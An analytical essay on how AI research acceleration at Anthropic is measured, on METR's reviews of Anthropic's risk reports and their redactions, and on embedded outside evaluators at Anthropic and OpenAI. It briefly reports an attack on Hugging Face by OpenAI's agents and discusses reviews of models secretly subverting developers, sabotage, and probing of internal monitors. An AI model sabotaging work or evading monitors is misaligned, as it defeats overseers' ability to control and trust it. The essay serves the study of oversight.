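Anthropic's February policy set the threshold at AI that would compress two years of progress into one, and its April clarification specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The August risk report instead compared the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

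| Wording | What someone would have to compare |
|---|---|
| Two years of progress in one | This year's progress with an earlier year's |
| Twice as fast as without AI | This year's progress with what the company would have achieved this year without AI |
| Twice as productive | A researcher's output with AI and without it |

Comparing this year's progress with last year's can give a very different answer from comparing it with what it would have been without AI. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI this year's progress would be half of last year's, and AI doubles it. Progress then matches last year's, so research appears not to have accelerated, even though AI doubled its pace. Conversely, a company that greatly expands its research staff might make two years of progress in one with no help from AI.

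Anthropic also changed what it measured. The February report relied on a survey of staff who used the models. By August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, with models scoring close to the top, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company's system cards also track progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

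| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | What users think a model can do | Few people, and they may misjudge |
| R&D Automation Index | The share of work that Claude leads | Claude models rate Claude's work |
| AECI trend | How fast benchmark scores rise | Covers work that is easy to grade |

The change of measures fails most of the continuity test that METR's time horizon revisions suggested. The three measures define acceleration differently, so a survey result can't be converted into a percentage of work or a rate of improvement. Linking them would require applying all three to the same series of models. Claude Opus 4.6 provides a small overlap, since the February report covered it and Anthropic also used its AECI score to fit a trend, but one model isn't enough to establish how two scales relate.

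Staff estimates and benchmark scores have also changed at different rates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Nobody claims that Anthropic's models are improving 12 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimates very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

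Even Anthropic's verdict is hard to follow from one report to the next. METR describes the February report as arguing that the risk from automated research was "very low". The blogger, commenting on the August report, describes the risk as "staying" at low. Either METR or the blogger misdescribed the earlier verdict, or Anthropic changed it between the two reports. A dated log of verdicts would show which.

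### The missing survey answer

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field.

METR found a simple error in the main evidence. One person had left a survey question blank, and Anthropic counted the blank as a "no" in its summary. Re-derivation can catch this kind of mistake, but only if someone compares the summary with the individual answers.

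A hypothetical survey shows that the miscount may not have mattered much. If ten people answer and all say no, the share of such staff who would say yes could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. If only nine answer, all saying no, the limit rises to 28%. If the missing tenth person would have said yes, including that answer raises the limit to 39%. All three limits are high because so few people answered, and more careful counting wouldn't change that.

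METR had more serious objections to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, since people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. That bias would normally make this survey err on the side of caution, but it doesn't guarantee a cautious answer, because people can overestimate their own speedup and still underestimate how close a model is to doing the whole job.

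Even with a better survey, the argument would have had a gap because Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might greatly accelerate research before then. A model that does half the work could start the feedback loop even if a person still has to choose every experiment.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields. There were also no public reports of the model automating such a field. The tests are the stronger reason. When a model is widely available, a lack of such reports is some evidence that it can't automate a field, but a company that had automated part of its own research might not disclose it.

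METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

The May review has two versions. One covers the risk report as METR received it, and the other covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The updated version still opens with the finding that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version. Keeping both versions is useful because a company can correct a mistake in a document that people have already relied on, and later readers of the corrected document won't know what the company first claimed.

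### Low risk, and perhaps past the threshold

Some evidence of a faster pace predated the August report. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

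A simple economic model shows how such an estimate works. If coding accounts for a share *a* of the value of research work, and everything else stays the same, then eight times as much code multiplies output by

8^*a*

This gives 1.7 if coding is a quarter of the work, 2 if it is a third and 2.8 if it is half. Like Kwa's calculation, this one assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the 8 becomes a 4, and coding would have to be half of the work for output to double.

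However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals. If good judgement is the company's scarcest resource, its researchers could run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much. So Kwa could be right about output, and Anthropic could also be right that its research wasn't moving twice as fast.

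Even the August report's own evidence left room for doubt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could request an outside review of the report, hadn't done so.

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report as part of a larger investigation inside Anthropic, with access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

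METR's verdict doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's claim. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that research has doubled in speed can truthfully say both that they don't believe it has and that it's plausible. As with the invented network test, the decision depends on how sure the company must be before it acts. If the company had to add safeguards unless it could rule out having crossed the threshold, METR's verdict would be enough to require them.

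Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. It appeared to her that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed, though this was her own reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy. She wrote this in November, using evidence up to October, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold.

In May, METR agreed that Anthropic's models hadn't automated research, but thought the evidence in the report was too weak to show it. In November, it agreed with Anthropic about the danger but doubted the claim about the threshold. The November doubt is more worrying in one respect, because a threshold meant as an early warning loses much of its value if the company learns months later that it had been crossed.

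### Two slopes and a ratio

The larger investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's account of what it received: benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing figures, records of efficiency gains, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, then published a redacted version as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

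Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement behind this estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This figure is a ratio of slopes. In its simplest form, an analyst picks a break date *τ* and fits two straight lines that meet there:

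*C*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁(*t* − *τ*) before *τ*

*C*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₂(*t* − *τ*) after *τ*

*R* = *b*₂ / *b*₁

*C* is the index score, *t* is time in years, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the points gained per year. *R* is the acceleration. The later slope on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 29 points would have taken about 23 months, which is why METR describes the last year as roughly two years of historical progress.

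Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect *R*, but stretching only the top of the scale would. The ratio therefore depends on whether a point near the top represents as much improvement as a point further down, which is hard to establish when the strongest models also take harder tests.

The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it because the calculation divides by an uncertain earlier slope. Underestimating that slope raises *R* by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers *R*. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. This estimate accounts only for uncertainty in fitting the lines, not for any doubt about whether benchmarks are the right thing to measure.

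Infobae reports METR's own doubts on that point. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like acceleration. However, automating more research tasks could make progress faster than the current trend suggests.

### What changes the 1.9

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the acceleration at 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added new models that Anthropic hadn't released, including three code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The increase therefore doesn't show that research sped up after Anthropic published the card. Both figures are also well inside METR's interval. An earlier card, for Claude Opus 5.5, had estimated at least 1.5, but a trend drawn through the three numbers would reflect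 changes in the data as well as the pace.

Including the unreleased models makes sense, because Anthropic's staff use them for research and the threshold concerns what happens inside the company. But readers need to know which kind of date the chart uses for each model. If it places released models at their release dates and unreleased ones at the end of training, the recent models will appear too early by comparison. For example, if the last model would have come out two months after it finished training, the same 29 points would have taken 14 months instead of 12, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

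Some of the data points may also be related. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, and suspects that each pair comes from the same pre-trained model. If so, the pairs add less information than separate models would, and an interval calculated as if they were independent would be too narrow.

The break date matters most if progress came in a jump, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic later assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line through eight earlier models that rose about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

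An invented example shows what a jump does to the ratio. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year throughout, except for a single jump of 6 points in April 2026. The underlying pace never changes. An analyst who compares the period from the break date to October 2026 with the earlier slope would get:

| Break date | Gain by October 2026 | Yearly rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 15 + 6 = 21 points in a year | 21 | 1.4 |
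| April 2026, before the jump | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 points in six months | 27 | 1.8 |
| April 2026, after the jump | 7.5 points in six months | 15 | 1.0 |

The jump alone could make progress look 80% faster, but real data contain more than one jump. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways and concluded that METR had ruled out a jump with no other change. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. This fit lowers the estimate considerably but still leaves a large acceleration.

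Statisticians have ways to decide whether a break is justified. Epoch AI compares a single straight line with one that can bend and chooses between them by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a straight-line fit it has the form

BIC = *n* ln(*E*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of models, *E* is the total squared error and *k* is the number of quantities the analyst fits. The lower score wins. A bend adds two quantities, its date and the change of slope. With 20 models, it has to reduce the squared error by at least 26% to be worth including. Epoch AI also tries smooth curves, such as a quadratic, which have no break date at all. Under one of those, there is no single ratio, because the acceleration depends on which two dates an analyst compares.

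Most of the acceleration disappears when other developers' models are included. Epoch's index, which covers released models from every company, has recently risen about 16 points a year against a trend of 14, a ratio of about 1.1.

| Choice of data or method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's figure, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Separate jump at Mythos, as dprkay drew it | 1.63 |
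| METR's later slope over Anthropic's older trend (29/13.6) | 2.1 |
| Best released model from any developer, on Epoch's index | about 1.1 |

The last row doesn't refute METR, because it covers the whole industry's released models, and Anthropic may have sped up while others didn't, or may have been catching up. Epoch's index and the AECI also use different scales. But the row is a good reason not to treat 1.9 as a measure of AI progress in general. The fourth row is also approximate, since Anthropic may have recalculated old scores between the two fits.

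### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A ratio of slopes can't show what caused the change. METR is confident that Anthropic's growth in training compute hadn't accelerated, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that these couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

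The 80% matters because of the August report's wording, which compared Anthropic's pace with what it would be without AI. Set the earlier pace at 1, so that the present pace is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without that contribution would be

1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.18

and AI would be making research 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times, as fast. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the figure would be 1.3. Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled the speed of its research therefore looks easier to defend under this wording. With AI's share at 80%, the slope ratio would have to reach about 2.7 before AI could be said to have doubled the pace.

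But this calculation ignores the help AI was already giving researchers before October 2025. If AI had been making their work 20% faster in the earlier period, the present figure would be about 1.9 instead of 1.6. The same observations can therefore put Anthropic comfortably below the threshold or very close to it, depending on the size of that earlier speedup, which nobody has published. I think the comparison with past progress is the better basis for a public threshold, because an outsider could at least check it against dated benchmark scores. The comparison without AI is closer to the actual concern, but it requires someone to estimate how fast research would have progressed without AI.

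METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next year. Over weeks of access, its researchers' understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more information, and METR isn't confident in its conclusion.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

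| Finding | What the public version contains | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| AECI rose 1.9 times as fast | The estimate, its interval and a chart of models | Redraw the chart and try other trend lines |
| About 80% of the speed-up comes from AI | The figure and some of the evidence | Only part of the reasoning |
| No major bottlenecks | The conclusion and METR's doubts about it | Almost nothing, since the analysis is missing |
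| Staff report large productivity gains | Poll results and a summary of interviews | Compare the averages, but not the individual answers |

dprkay's work shows the limits of this. A reader with the chart can leave out unreleased models, move the break or separate the Mythos jump. Starting from the chart, though, nobody can check that Anthropic graded the benchmarks correctly or tested old and new models with equal effort.

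Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes the same admission in a German translation of METR's summary. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates and that members of its team disagreed on some points.

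Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. He thought the company had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the decision.

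The argument is reasonable for details of training methods or experiments that worked. It is weaker for the calculation behind the 80%, at least in outline. An uncertainty range for AI's contribution, or a list of the other causes METR considered and the weight it gave each, wouldn't obviously tell a competitor how to train a better model. Anthropic was also preparing to go public that month, which gave it another reason to control what people learned about its research.

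The report drew criticism from several sides. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who wrote that the report "is missing too much". The article also reports frustration among people who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation. Cotra was much more alarmed by the findings but agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

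The missing data also affects the dispute over how well benchmarks reflect real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses little from Anthropic because the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's. His objection to benchmarks applies directly to METR's finding of 1.9, which is a benchmark result. Anthropic removed most of the internal evidence that might answer this objection.

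McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. That report would be most useful if it gave a fixed definition of the threshold and AECI scores for old and new models from a single calculation. Two weeks after METR's assessment, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tried another way of providing checkable evidence, publishing results relevant to research acceleration that came only from public models. This approach doesn't depend on Anthropic's confidential information, but it can't measure the pace of research inside the company.

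### The reviews of sabotage risk

METR had disagreed much less with Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately take harmful actions in its work. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with this assessment and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic had made its case mainly with information it also published, and the non-public text was short.

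METR also largely agreed with the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. As in the May review of automated research, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of the text, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) drew on its own time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, early results from several unreleased tests, the public system card and non-public material from Anthropic. METR could use what it knew about the model to judge Anthropic's argument, but for the pace of research it had to rely mainly on data that Anthropic supplied.

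*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, was a much lighter review and drew only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments. The review's argument needed little internal data, which may be why it was published intact while the acceleration assessment lost most of its best evidence.

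## Access, independence and redaction in outside reviews

The public learned very little from METR's first work with developers, its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR ran them under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to reveal what it found. It later asked people not to say that it had audited either model, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the tests as informal pilots that didn't provide meaningful oversight. A clean result would have meant little to readers, because they couldn't know how thoroughly METR had tested the models or whether it could have reported a problem.

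Readers who can't see the evidence behind a review have to judge it partly by the terms under which it was done. They need to know which questions the reviewer examined, what records and systems it could access, who chose the employees it spoke to, who paid for the review, who had final say over the text, and whether the reviewer could disclose what the company withheld.

The choice of interviewees shows how much these terms can matter. Suppose 5 of the 100 people on a research team know about a serious problem, and a reviewer interviews 15 of the 100. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance of missing all five is

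C(95, 15) / C(100, 15) ≈ 0.44

so there is a 56% chance of meeting at least one person who knows. If the company picks the 15 and leaves those five out, the chance is zero. The published report would mention "15 interviews" in both cases.

A company's right to approve publication distorts the published reviews as a group, even if each one is accurate. If six of ten reviews are favourable, and the company releases all six but only two of the four unfavourable ones, 75% of the reviews readers see are favourable instead of 60%. A right to redact does less damage when the reviewer can say where the gaps are, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

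### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels. In outline, they are:

| Level | Access | Confidence it can support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited time with particular systems, and some non-public information | The claims hold if the company's own account is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Much more internal information, covering the company's practices as well as its systems | The auditor has checked more of that account, but deliberate deception could still succeed |
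| AAL-3 | Deeper and longer access, with less dependence on what the company supplies | Serious deception would be hard to sustain |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | The claims hold even if the company tries to deceive the auditor |

In the invented network test with 50 runs, an AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's summary and some transcripts. An AAL-2 auditor might read all 50 transcripts and ask the engineers why eight runs crashed. Neither could easily tell if the developer had made 80 runs and deleted the 30 most alarming. Detecting that would take records the developer couldn't alter, the sort of evidence the upper levels require.

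Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels rate the audit, not the company, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor.

### What the evaluators asked for

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions for embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and data:

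1. Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on their findings. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. The developer may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process.
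4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to keep after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes private conversations with relevant staff.

The third condition contains a broad exception. Anthropic defended its redactions in the acceleration assessment partly as commercially sensitive, and "critical interests in intellectual property" might well cover them. The time limit seems to stop a company from delaying publication indefinitely, but it doesn't guarantee that the redacted passages will be published later.

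Some signatories evaluate models for a living, so they have a stake in getting more access to them. They include three leaders of Transluce, an evaluation organisation that OpenAI has since brought in, and employees of METR and SecureBio, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. But evaluators also know best which restrictions spoil an evaluation, and most of the conditions would bind them as well as the developers.

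The Forum's letter gives a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and the Forum cites METR's May 2026 risk report as an early use of the standard. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

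On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access, as Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. METR also said that, under its transparency policies, its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work. That commitment is useful even if a developer refuses private interviews, because METR can still tell readers that it held none.

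### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced the next day that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

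Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But narrow categories can still cover much of the evidence, as METR's acceleration assessment showed three weeks later.

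METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside reviewers. Organisations in the first do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. The third adds employee-like access. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. While SecureBio still needs approval to publish, a favourable review from it deserves somewhat less weight, because readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved a harsh one.

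The company is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and holding early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR also restricts access on its side to prevent leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR already sorted its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Restricting access to the team's work is reasonable for an organisation that works with competing developers. METR's *Updates* also lists two security incidents in 2026, though METR believes that neither exposed sensitive information. But the restriction means that fewer colleagues can check the team's analysis for mistakes.

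Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe what each organisation will do.

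| Organisation | What it will assess |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and later the monitoring of its models |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training |
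| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |

These subjects are well chosen, since earlier outside tests usually came just before a model's release and couldn't show what training had rewarded. METR would set its own priorities within the chosen training run, searching its records and experimenting on saved versions of the model. The agreement on monitoring was still preliminary, but OpenAI has reason to want that assessment, because METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

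Apollo has published the most detail about the terms of its review. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive for subversion (covertly undermining human control), that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is that certain behaviour did not occur, so the limits on access matter a great deal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report from TechCrunch, says access will cover only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. If a model attempted subversion once in a year and Apollo's access covered a third of that year, Apollo would have one chance in three of even having the right logs. Apollo's finding should therefore name the models and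 dates it covers, or readers will assume it applies to the whole company.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore can't safely raise a problem privately through Apollo.

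Apollo can't publish a claim solely because someone made it in an approved conversation. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo has to establish this independently, such as from the system's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation (a statement by the company that the information is correct). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

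This procedure helps by keeping office rumours out of a public report and producing an attestation that people can later hold OpenAI to. But if OpenAI refuses, readers can't tell whether the engineer was wrong, the information was confidential or it was embarrassing, because they would see the same sentence in all three cases. Apollo describes publicity as the remedy for such a dispute, but an outside arbiter who could see the logs and rule on the refusal would tell readers more.

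OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. These are good terms for disclosing gaps, but OpenAI still controls how much of the evidence the public sees.

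Set against the Forum's conditions, the two companies' arrangements look like this:

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic selected it | OpenAI selected all four, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations | One with full access, others at a lower tier | Four, on different subjects |
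| Open terms and findings | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions | Apollo can publish its terms and report redactions and refused attestations |
| Access equal to senior staff | Close, with three excluded categories | Selected models, records and employees |

Goodfire meets the first condition least well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing is some evidence of independence, but work intended mainly for the developer is closer to consultancy than to a public review, even if Goodfire publishes some of its findings.

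The pilot also falls short of Altman's promise in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor might learn from Slack about a problem that nobody had thought to record formally. Von Arx values interviews for a similar reason, because employees "tell you what you're missing".

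OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that assessors also have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

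OpenAI is technically right that the industry has no agreed standard, but it could have followed the conditions that the Forum had published two months earlier or the example of Anthropic, which had already given METR broader access. OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House accord that it signed in September. The accord only commits companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026), and the pilot plausibly meets that commitment. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from it, though he welcomes the pilot and hopes it will lead to more.

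Apollo partly agrees with the critics. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, it thinks a truly independent assessment needs the same access an employee has, including access to records a developer might prefer to hide. Apollo accepted less access in return for the right to explain the limits publicly.

### Three dismissals

In early October, while OpenAI was negotiating with evaluators, it fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

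In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

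KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, but did not say publicly what else had happened.

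Both accounts connect the dismissals with outside evaluators, but they disagree about whether the employees broke a rule and whether that was the real reason. Korbak believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he and Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them over their contact with evaluators. In Korbak's case, this confuses the reason he was given with the one he suspected. A dated account of what each person shared, with whom and against which rule would do much to settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

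The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI hasn't dropped METR, which is one of the four assessors in the pilot. Their other fear, that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders, is harder to check. Their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership warned of a chilling effect, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid their personal phones would be searched for messages to third parties. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations on working with outside researchers. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who saw them may say less in interviews, and an assessor can't tell from the answers what they left out.

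### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

A review can meet every condition on access and still change nothing. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, four researchers led by Stephen Casper looked for public evidence of companies' responses to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

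| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
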